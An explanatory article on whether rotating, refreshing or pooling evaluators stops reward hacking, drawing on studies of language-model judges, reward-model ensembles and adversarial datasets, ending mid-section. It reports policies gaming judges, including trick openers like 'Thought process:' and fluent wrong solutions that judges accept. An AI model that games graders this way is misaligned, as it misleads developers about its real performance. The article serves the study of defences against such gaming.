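# Does rotating or refreshing evaluators prevent gaming, or select for universal exploits?

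## What it means to rotate, refresh or pool evaluators

In machine learning, an evaluator is anything that turns a system's behaviour into a score: a set of test questions with an answer key, a leaderboard, a person who rates replies, or another AI model that does the rating. Developers use these scores to train systems and to choose between finished ones. But the score only approximates what developers want, and a system under enough pressure to raise it may do so without improving the actual work. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking. One proposed defence is to keep changing the evaluator, so that no weakness lasts long enough for a system to learn it. However, constant change might instead favour tricks that work on every evaluator.

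### A case of gaming

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on reasoning questions and used a second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge read the question, a reference answer and the model's response, then returned YES or NO, and each YES earned a reward of 1. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had stopped answering the questions and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept returning YES.

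Judges differ a lot in how easily this fools them. When Zhao and colleagues submitted only the phrase "Thought process:" as the answer to questions from a multi-subject test set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted it 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%.

Exploits can also look plausible. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on grade-school maths. A 3-billion-parameter judge saw each problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. Over 150 training steps, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 problems outside the training set rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers that the paper's judges accepted were mostly fluent worked solutions. One, from a companion run with a stronger judge, is correct until the last step, which adds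 5 + 8 + 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy with this reward, but made no detectable gain with judge rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter model made no detectable gain with either reward, so the judge alone can't explain its lack of progress.

The policy is the model being trained, and the optimizer is whatever searches for high scores, here the training algorithm. A grader is a model or person that scores individual outputs, such as a language-model judge. The proxy score is the number that training pushes up, here the judge's verdict. The gold score is a separate, more trusted measure that nobody optimizes, here accuracy against the answer key. An exploit is an output pattern that raises the proxy score without raising real quality. A grader's false-positive rate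 is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

### How a score steers a model

Besides judges that return verdicts, developers use reward models, which output a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard method. People, or increasingly other AI models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single score r, and train it to score the preferred response higher. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of winning. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The reward model learns whatever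 separated winners from losers in its data, so if longer responses tended to win, it will give higher scores for length.

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the grader scores them all, and the user gets the top one. The policy doesn't change, but this is still optimization, and with a large n it is a powerful search. If one response in a thousand contains something the grader badly overrates, a batch of 1,000 will include at least one about 63% of the time.

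Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy answers the same question several times (64 in that work, 8 in Wang's). The grader scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers that scored above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Suppose a judge accepts two answers out of eight, scoring them 1 and the other six 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two accepted answers get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58. The calculation doesn't depend on why the judge accepted an answer, so a wrong answer that it accepts gets the same +1.73 as a right one.

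### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how far a proxy score can be optimized before it misleads. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy while tracking both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Overoptimization is the stage after the peak, when the proxy score is still rising but the gold score is falling.

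Gao and colleagues related the gold score R to d, the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). For best-of-n the fit was R = d(α − βd), and for reinforcement learning it was R = d(α − β log d), where α measures how much early optimization raises the gold score and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. By the first formula, the best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. They fitted the best-of-n curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses and found that it still held at 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, and a larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably more.

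That work used models of GPT-3's generation, but later studies have found the pattern too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same equation to training methods that have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a revised law that closely fits results from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall when training with a language-model judge that checked medical answers against a list of criteria. A stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In Wang's runs, by contrast, accuracy never detectably rose, and the policy learned almost directly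 to exploit errors that the judge had been making from the start.

### Four ways to change the evaluator

In all of these runs, the evaluator stayed the same throughout. Refreshing means replacing it or retraining it with new material, often chosen because it defeats the current model. The most familiar version is refreshing the test questions, as schools do every year. The maintainers of a maths benchmark might retire last season's problems, write new ones of similar difficulty, and check the answers against a key as before.

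A developer can also retrain the grader. *DeepSeekMath* describes doing this repeatedly. After a round of training, the policy's latest outputs become new training data for the reward model, mixed with 10% of older data so that it doesn't forget, and the policy then trains against the updated version. Zhao and colleagues retrained only once. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train an existing judge. On the multi-subject test set, the retrained judges accepted the known trick phrases at most 0.2% of the time, although none of those phrases was among the added fragments. However, the test used a fixed list of phrases, and a policy in training can search for new ones.

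Rotation uses one evaluator at a time and changes which one. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies how to learn which reward model suits which prompt, but two of its baselines are simple forms of rotation. One draws a reward model at random from a set of four for each training batch, and the other goes through the four in a fixed order. Across three reasoning benchmarks, these baselines averaged 74.7% and 75.0% accuracy. Training on the average of all four scores gave 73.7%, and using only the reward model with the best leaderboard rank gave 74.9%. So rotation did no harm there, but final accuracies can't show whether it delayed or prevented overoptimization.

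Pooling means scoring every output with several graders at once, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five reward models and tried several ways of combining the scores. The choice matters. If four members give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it −3, the median is 2, the mean is 1, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1. The low score doesn't affect the median, but it is enough to make the last result negative. None of these formulas can correct shared error, meaning mistakes that all the graders make on the same outputs.

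### Memorized answers and exploited rules

People often confuse two failures that need different fixes. A model may have seen the test questions and answers during training, so it can recite answers it couldn't work out. Or it may have learned something about how the evaluator awards points. New questions fix the first failure because the model can't have memorized answers to problems that hadn't been written yet. They do little about the second, because a model can use an exploit such as answering "Solution" on any question. Wang's judge accepted more and more wrong answers even on problems that the policy had never trained on.

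A developer can tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time. If the score drops sharply on fresh questions of equal difficulty under the same scoring rule, the model was probably reciting memorized answers. If the score holds up on fresh questions but drops sharply when a different grader reads the same answers, the model was exploiting the original grader. Replacing a benchmark's questions every month while keeping the same language-model judge for years addresses only recitation.

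### Two hypotheses

The optimistic view, which can be called the stable-target hypothesis, is that an exploit needs a fixed target. Yang and colleagues write that "a criterion rewarded identically at every step is a stable target." Their example is a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. This satisfies the criterion "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the content, and each success strengthens the habit. If the criterion counts at only some steps, the habit is rewarded less reliably, while a better answer should still score well under almost any selection of criteria. Their method therefore leaves out a random part of the criteria at each step.

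The universal-exploit hypothesis is consistent with most of that but more pessimistic. Changing the grader penalizes grader-specific exploits, which work on one grader and fail on the others, but not universal exploits, which work on every evaluator in the pool and carry over to evaluators outside it. Such exploits may well exist. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that wrong answers learned against one judge also passed judges from other model families.

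An example with invented numbers shows where the views differ. Suppose a policy can solve 30% of its problems honestly, and four graders accept every correct answer. If grader A is used alone, a trick that always fools only A scores 1.0 per problem and honest work scores 0.3, so the trick wins. If one of the four graders is drawn at random each time, the trick averages 0.25 and honest work wins, as the stable-target hypothesis predicts. But a trick that fools all four graders scores 1.0 with or without rotation, and rotation has removed its main competitor, the trick that fools only A. The disagreement is therefore mostly about two factual questions: whether universal exploits exist for a given pool, and whether training finds them before it finds better answers.

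Scores from the graders in the pool can't settle this, because they rise in either case. Scores from a grader that the policy never trained against are more informative. If the pool's scores rise and the outside grader's hardly move, the policy has learned the pool's peculiarities. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern for a single fixed judge. Rewards from the training judge, Qwen3-4B, rose quickly, while scores from the stronger gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

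If the outside grader's score rises too, the cause could be real improvement or a universal exploit. Telling them apart requires an external anchor, a source of truth that doesn't depend on any grader's opinion, such as a known answer or a program that either runs or fails. Zhou used an exact-match check on the final answer, which the judge never saw and which was never used in training. A rotated or pooled run supports the stable-target hypothesis if the anchor score rises along with the graders' scores, and supports universal exploits if every grader's score rises while the anchor score stays flat.

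The outside grader also has to be independent of the training grader. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick responses by best-of-n, then rescored them with others. Reward models built on the same pretrained network as the first gave the chosen responses higher scores than those built on different networks, so a grader that shares its pretrained network with the training grader will miss some of the gaming. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the outside grader is less of a problem, because it shifts the whole curve of its scores and can't make the curve bend down while the proxy score climbs, though errors that change as the policy changes could.

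If a changing evaluator slows learning, a rotated run may appear free of gaming at step 200 only because it has so far been optimized less than the fixed-grader run. A fair comparison needs long runs, or a check that both policies have reached about the same proxy score.

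## Mathematical results on rotated and pooled graders

### Drawing a grader at random

Suppose a developer has J graders and draws one at random for each response, with equal chances, and the policy can't tell which one it will get. If grader j gives response y the score r_j(y), the expected reward for y is

[r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + r_J(y)] / J

This is also the score y would get if all J graders read it and the developer took the mean. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, each response moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes that response more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Drawing a grader at random therefore gives the same expected update as averaging the scores. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with yes/no verdicts REINFORCE maximizes the plain probability of acceptance.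 With a random grader, it therefore maximizes that probability averaged over the pool.

So even when the grader changes at random, over many updates the policy trains against a fixed target, the pool's average score. Any exploit that raises this average earns a steady reward. This weakens the simple form of the stable-target hypothesis, because random changes protect against an exploit only as far as averaging would. The same reasoning applies to Yang and colleagues' random omission of criteria. If all criteria had equal weight and every step kept the same number of them, the expected score would equal the full-checklist score. Any benefit would then have to come from another source, such as the extra noise or the way the training algorithm rescales rewards.

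In an example of this effect with invented numbers, graders A, B and C judge a policy that can behave in three ways. It can use an A-only exploit, which A accepts 90% of the time and the others never accept. It can use a shared exploit, which each grader accepts 40% of the time. Or it can work honestly and succeed 25% of the time, with all three graders accepting the successes and rejecting the failures.

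With A as the only grader, the A-only exploit earns 0.90 per attempt, far more than the other strategies. When the grader is chosen at random, the A-only exploit averages 0.30, the shared exploit 0.40 and honest work 0.25. Rotation changes which exploit earns the most, but honest work earns the least in both cases.

An advantage of this kind can quickly dominate a policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO against a fallible answer-checker on only 320 responses. The share of the policy's test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions.

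Rotation can give noisier rewards than averaging. Under rotation, the A-only exploit earns a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, a standard deviation of 0.46. Under averaging, it earns 1/3 in 90% of attempts and 0 in the rest, a standard deviation of 0.10. To measure this exploit's value equally precisely, rotation needs 21 times as many responses. That is seven times as many grader calls, since rotation uses one call per response and averaging uses three. If the three graders always give the same verdict on a shared exploit, averaging removes no noise.

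### Where rotation and averaging diverge

The equivalence fails if the policy can identify the grader. In the example, a policy that knew which grader it faced would use the A-only exploit on A and the shared exploit on B and C, for an average score of (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.57. If the graders' scores were averaged instead, it could score at most 0.40. A developer can reveal the grader's identity by accident, for example by sending all maths problems to one grader and all essays to another, or by using a different prompt format for each.

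It also fails if the policy learns faster than the graders change. In a simple model, the log odds between two behaviours shift at every step in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Suppose the policy starts with one A-only exploit for every 100 shared ones, and each grader's turn is long enough for a reward difference of 1 to multiply the odds by e¹⁰. During A's turn, the A-only exploit earns 0.5 more reward than the shared one, so its odds are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, and it becomes the more common of the two. B's and C's turns then reverse this. If the turns were a hundredth as long, A's turn would change the odds by only 5%, and the policy would respond to the average of the graders. With long turns, the final policy depends on which grader came last.

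Retraining a reward model between complete rounds of policy training is a form of rotation in which each reward model is used for a whole round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) discusses combining the reward models from all the rounds so far, which is pooling. The drawback is that after k rounds the developer has to run k reward models in parallel.

GRPO breaks the equivalence even when the developer draws graders at random, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group of answers. Davis and Recht show that, for large groups, GRPO maximizes approximately 2·arcsin(√t), where t is the acceptance probability. This function is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. With one grader and one question, the transformation doesn't change the best policy, because whatever raises t also raises the function. With several graders, the transformation matters if the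 developer draws one grader for the whole group, because GRPO then maximizes the average of the transformed probabilities instead of the average probability.

In the example, always using the A-only exploit now scores (2.50 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.83, always working honestly scores 1.05, and the shared exploit still scores highest, at 1.37. This puts honest work ahead of the A-only exploit, reversing their order under plain averaging. Even if A accepted its exploit every time, that exploit would only tie with honest work. The improvement is partial, because a policy choosing between the two would score best by using the A-only exploit about 29% of the time. If the developer instead draws a fresh grader for each response within the group, only the average acceptance probability counts, and the original ranking returns.

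When two graders' scores are added together, GRPO can give a response the same training signal whether it passes one grader or both. If both graders reject one response in a group of two, and the other response passes one or both graders, the totals are 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO turns both pairs into −0.71 and +0.71. If the developer rescales each grader's scores separately and then adds them, the signal is ±0.71 when one grader accepts and ±1.41 when both do. The paper deals with rewards for different goals, such as correctness and format, but the arithmetic also applies to rival graders. Drawing one grader per group gives half of the separately rescaled signal on average, so it keeps the two-to-one ratio that pooling the totals loses. Under either method, a response that convinces both graders is reinforced twice as strongly on average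 as one that convinces a single grader, whether it is a correct answer or a universal exploit.

### More graders or a stricter rule

With three graders, the A-only exploit still beats honest work, 0.30 to 0.25. With ten, it averages only 0.09. In general, an exploit that one grader accepts with probability a, and the others never accept, averages a/J. This falls below an honest success rate of h once J exceeds a/h, so here four graders are enough. Harder tasks require more graders. If honest attempts succeeded only 5% of the time, it would take 19. An exploit that works on only part of the pool can also beat honest work. One that three of the ten graders accept 90% of the time averages 0.27, compared with 0.25 for honest work. The shared exploit averages 0.40 however many graders there are.

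The other option is to change how the verdicts combine. For yes/no verdicts, the median is a majority vote, and the minimum requires every grader to accept. The table gives the expected reward for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Grader A alone | Random grader, or mean of three | Median (majority) | Minimum (all must accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only exploit | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared exploit, acceptances independent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.064 |
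| Shared exploit, acceptances coincide | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Honest work | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The median and the minimum both eliminate the A-only exploit, but the mean doesn't. Only the minimum can make honest work the best choice, and only if the graders are independent enough in whether they accept the shared exploit. If the three graders share a single verdict in some fraction of cases and judge independently in the rest, the shared exploit becomes a better choice than honest work once that fraction passes 55%.

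*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves a general version of this for a model in which one common factor shifts all the judges' decisions. If each of n judges approves a bad proposal with probability p, independent judges approve it unanimously with probability pⁿ. Any positive correlation raises that probability, and as the correlation approaches 1, unanimity, majority and a rule that needs only one approval all perform like a single judge.

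*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a classical fact about probability to show that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose each of the three graders accepts the shared exploit 40% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Any two then accept the same attempt 28% of the time, but all three could do so as rarely as 16% of the time (if no attempt is accepted by exactly one grader) or as often as 28% (if no attempt is accepted by exactly two). Honest work, at 25%, beats the exploit in the first case and loses to it in the second. To judge how safe the pool is, a developer has to count unanimous errors directly.

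Strict rules also reject more correct answers, which the table does not show. If each grader independently rejects 10% of correct answers, requiring all three to accept cuts the reward for honest work from 0.25 to 0.18, and requiring ten cuts it to 0.09. The right strictness depends on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one is worse. Li and Hai tested this on panels drawn from 28 language models. Setting the number of required approvals by how bad each error is, while assuming that errors were independent, lowered the expected loss from 60.3 under majority voting to 52.5. Allowing for correlation lowered it to 50.8. But those panels judged a fixed set of items, and no policy was adapting to them.

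### How correlation limits averaging

For graders that give numerical scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. They treat each grader's score as the response's true quality plus an error (plus an offset for the prompt, which doesn't affect which response wins). Let every grader's error have mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two graders' errors. The variance of the mean error contains J individual variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J², so

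Var(mean error) = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging J graders whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ gives the same error variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent graders. This number is called the effective number of graders. At ρ = 0.6, five graders count as about 1.5 and fifty as about 1.6, and no pool can count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.67. At ρ = 0.2, five graders count as 2.8 and fifty as 4.6. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three model families counted as about 1.5.

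Majority voting has a similar limit. In Li and Hai's model, if each judge is right 80% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee errs 13.9% of the time. Five independent judges of the same quality would err only 5.8% of the time.

A small error variance isn't enough by itself, because an optimizer looks for the responses with the largest errors. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the damage in best-of-n selection, with K responses ranked by their average score. If v is the variance of the mean error and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality, apart from the prompt offset, is at most

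√(2v log K)

This follows from how slowly the largest of K random draws grows as K increases. With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, the bound on overstatement is 3.7 points for one grader. At ρ = 0.6, it is 3.1 for five graders and 2.9 for fifty. If the graders' errors were independent, it would be 1.7 for five and 0.5 for fifty. The quality lost, compared with picking the best of the K responses, is at most twice the bound on overstatement. This second bound is loose. In simulations with 120 combinations of pool size, correlation and K, the average loss never exceeded 12% of it.

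The bound grows with the square root of log K, so going from 1,000 responses to a million raises it by only 41%. But it depends heavily on the assumption about extreme errors, and an exploit is typically a rare, large error. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that every grader overrates by 10 points, and the scores are otherwise perfect. The error variance is only 0.1, so the formula gives a ceiling of about 1.2 points for K = 1,000. Yet most batches of that size contain the trick, and whenever a response with the trick is selected, its score is 10 points too high. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that covariance alone doesn't rule out such errors. They offer a second bound that drops the assumption about extreme errors but requires a known range of scores and two separate measures of true quality. The errors in those measures must average zero and be uncorrelated with each other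 and with the pool's error. On real maths problems this bound was uninformative, because they had only 80 pairs of responses to estimate the variance and needed roughly 100,000.

Reinforcement learning fits the assumptions even less well. The bounds extend to searches that react to earlier scores only if the next response's error stays centred on zero with the same limited spread, whatever the search has already found. A policy that has learned an exploit violates this condition, because its next response will probably contain the exploit again. Afrin and Shihab explicitly exclude training in which the policy evolves with the grading, so their results are most useful for best-of-n selection. In training, the formula for the effective number of graders still describes errors on a given set of responses, but ρ can rise as the policy moves towards responses that fool every grader.

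If correlated graders hold little independent information, more sophisticated ways of combining them shouldn't help much, and Afrin and Shihab found no clear benefit when they compared several. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Taking the mean of their scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the minimum, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and weighting the graders by their error covariances each reached 10.8%, and the best single grader reached 7.5%. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

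### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Developers often take disagreement among graders as a warning sign, but it doesn't reflect errors that the graders share. Suppose each grader's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u_j, all independent of one another. Averaging the scores of J graders leaves an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the graders' scores around their mean, is Var(u)(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c. Graders can therefore agree closely on a response that all of them overrate, or disagree widely while their average is accurate.

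Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate a response's true quality from an error that all the graders share. Adding some amount h to the true quality and subtracting h from every grader's error leaves the scores unchanged, along with every statistic computed from them. If five graders each give a response 8 points, its quality might be 8 and their errors zero, or its quality might be 3 and every error +5. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because h can vary from response to response.

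Detecting a shared error therefore requires an external anchor or further assumptions about the errors. If a developer uses one stronger judge as the anchor, that judge's mistakes enter every grader's measured error and look like an error the graders share. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, adding noise of variance 1 to the anchor raised the estimate to 1.63. Using two anchors with independent noise, and taking the covariance between the two sets of measured errors, gave an estimate of 0.623.

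Independent anchors are hard to find, however. Afrin and Shihab kept two reward models from different families out of the pool. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, and the scores don't show which.

### No monotone rule escapes a shared signal

Zhou proves a result that covers every monotone rule for combining judges' verdicts, provided the rule accepts when every judge does. A rule is monotone if changing one judge's verdict from reject to accept never changes the overall verdict from accept to reject. Majority voting, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights all qualify. Suppose each wrong answer has plausibility s, and judge i accepts it with probability q_i(s). Zhou assumes that a more plausible answer is never less likely to convince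 any judge, and that the judges decide independently once s is fixed.

Under these conditions, making a wrong answer more plausible can never lower its chance of acceptance. The proof assigns each judge a random number between 0 and 1, and the judge accepts if that number is below q_i(s). If s rises while these numbers stay fixed, each q_i(s) rises or stays the same, so a judge can switch only from rejecting to accepting. The same is then true of a monotone rule. The rule's chance of accepting is also at least the chance that all the judges accept, which is q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × q_J(s). If every judge is nearly certain to accept, this product is close to 1, and so is the chance that the rule accepts.

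For example, suppose three judges grade a policy's answers. Half of the wrong answers look weak, and each judge accepts 10% of them. The other half look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of them. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If the verdicts were independent across all wrong answers, all three judges would accept 12.5% of them. If the verdicts are independent only within each half, all three accept (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2, or 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, unanimous acceptance rises to 73%, and majority acceptance rises from 50% to 97%.

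Stricter rules still accept fewer moderately plausible errors, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that the policy can produce answers that convince every judge. Zhou notes that the pool is safe if at least one judge rejects every plausible wrong answer the policy can reach and the rule lets that judge block acceptance. But if the policy can reach answers that convince every judge, correct and incorrect answers among them earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favor the correct ones.

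One way to avoid this problem is to use a rule that isn't monotone. Li and Hai show that if judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote, and the best rule may reject unanimously approved proposals. Their result holds for a fixed stream of proposals, but a policy trained against such a rule could learn to produce proposals that one judge rejects.

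A more promising approach is to compare answers instead of judging plausibility. Zhou considers a judge that commits to its own answer before using the candidate answer, and accepts only if the two match. If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. A judge that solves 93% of them accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers, however convincing they look. This method requires a judge that can solve the task and answers that can be compared exactly.

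### Do real models fit a single shared signal?

The judges in Zhou's experiments unanimously accepted 55% of wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if their judgments were independent. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but several overlapping signals would produce the same pattern. Judges may also have opposite tastes. If one prefers brief answers and another prefers detailed ones, no single ranking by plausibility suits both, and an exploit needs a style that satisfies them both.

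Li and Hai's data allow a closer test of Zhou's model. They used half of their items to estimate how each judge behaves and how judges' errors are related, then predicted the losses of committees on the other half. Predictions that assumed independent errors explained 84.0% of the variation in the losses. Adding one common factor raised this to 90.6%, and letting each pair of judges have its own correlation raised it to 96.7%. One shared signal therefore accounts for a good part, but not all, of the variation that independence misses. The test somewhat disadvantages Zhou's model, however, because Li and Hai's common factor affects all judges equally, while Zhou lets each judge respond to plausibility in its own way.

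Chen found a larger discrepancy between the predicted and observed rates at which all models fail together. The 67 models in that study answered competition maths problems instead of grading answers, so the result bears on graders only indirectly. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). A bell-curve model with one common factor, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted only 2.3%. The gap grew with the size of the pool. There was none for two models, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the one-factor prediction. That ratio is uncertain because there were so few joint failures, and Chen's 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.4.

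Chen's explanation is a common shock. With probability π every model fails a question, and otherwise each of the m models fails independently with probability α, so all of them fail with probability π + (1 − π)α^m. If π is 5% and α is 30%, three models fail together 7.6% of the time and ten fail together 5.0% of the time, and adding more models can't bring the figure below 5%. This contradicts the bell-curve calculations, including the limits on majority voting, but not Zhou's proposition, which doesn't assume a particular distribution for the shared signal. A question that every model fails is an extreme value of that signal. If graders also fail this way, a pool can look diverse in every pairwise comparison and still have a fixed share of errors that no additional grader will catch.

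## Datasets refreshed with examples that defeat the current model

Adding graders can't catch an error that all of them share, but new test material might, if people look for cases that models get wrong. Language researchers tried this with datasets between 2019 and 2022. The dataset is the evaluator here, since a classifier trains on one part of it and is scored on its accuracy on another part. Gaming means relying on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right label in that dataset but not elsewhere.

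Much of this work used natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a short statement, then decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. With three equally common labels, guessing gets 33%. But in *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained a model without the passages, and it still got 72% on SNLI, a popular NLI dataset, because many labels could be predicted from the statements' wording.

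In these studies, people searched for the classifiers' weaknesses, and the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so the results measure robustness (accuracy on difficult or unfamiliar inputs) and coverage (how much of the task the data includes). No one trained a policy to seek out exploits, so the results are only indirect evidence about a policy rewarded for fooling its evaluator.

### How a round works

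Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe an open-source web platform for running this process. Adversarial NLI, which supplied the platform's first three rounds of NLI data, worked as follows:

1. The organizers train the best model they can on existing data. This is the target model.
2. A writer gets a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement that fits the label but that the target model will misclassify. The writer sees the model's prediction at once and can try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
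3. Other people check each statement that fooled the model. If two of them agree with the writer's label, the example counts as a verified failure. A third person settles disagreements, and the organizers discard examples that remain in dispute.
4. The organizers set some verified failures aside as a test set. The other examples, including those that the model got right, become training data.
5. They train a new model on everything collected so far and start the next round.

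In one example, the passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model classified this claim as implied by the passage.

Selecting new questions because the current model fails them makes each new test set harder but also less typical. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, instead refresh their questions by date.

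By 2021 Dynabench hosted four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Verified failures ranged from 33% of all examples for NLI to 44% for hate speech. After four rounds, the hate-speech project's final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, substantially better than the earlier rounds' models.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

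The target models became harder to fool. Verified failures fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second. They rose slightly to 8.6% in the third, which added news, fiction and other new sources, but fell to 6.9% on the Wikipedia passages that all three rounds used. Some of this improvement came not from the new data but from replacing BERT, the first round's target, with RoBERTa, a stronger model, in the later rounds.

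The second and third rounds also included a form of rotation. Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds and drew one at random as the target for each attempt, so that the writers, who were the optimizer here, couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. RoBERTa models trained on the same data as the targets scored 19.3% on the second round's test set and 20.4% on the third's, well below chance. The scores would have been much higher if each example had fooled only the model drawn for it. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

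BERT also had many of these weaknesses. After training on the first round's data, it got 32.6% on the second round's test set, and after training on the first two rounds, it got 33.4% on the third's. Both scores are no better than guessing, although BERT scored about 86% on an ordinary NLI dataset. So rotation among similar models left many shared weaknesses for people to find. No comparison group wrote against a single fixed RoBERTa, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rotation made those weaknesses a larger share of what the writers found.

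Retraining fixed some of the problems. RoBERTa trained on all three rounds scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, with no loss on the older datasets. But a version given no passages scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two. Access to the passages added only about two points there, compared with about 21 on SNLI. The new data had weaker shortcuts than SNLI, but the models still showed little understanding of the passages.

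### Why three rounds can help

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied how far this process can go in principle. Let D be the distribution of all the cases that matter, and D₀ the distribution that ordinary data collection produces. In each round, model builders produce a classifier whose error on the current data is at most ε. Annotators then return a representative sample of everything in D that the classifier gets wrong. The next round's data is an equal mixture of D₀ and the mistakes from every round so far:

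D₁ = ½ D₀ + ½ (mistakes of h₀)

D₂ = ⅓ D₀ + ⅓ (mistakes of h₀) + ⅓ (mistakes of h₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the first two classifiers. Shirali and colleagues call this chain a path dynamic benchmark. They assume that a perfect classifier exists and that each round has unlimited data. The assumptions are generous, particularly the one about annotators, who in practice find only some of a model's mistakes.

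If the model builders always reached zero error on the current data, no classifier would repeat an earlier mistake. At most one of three classifiers would then get any given case wrong, so a majority vote of the three would always be right.

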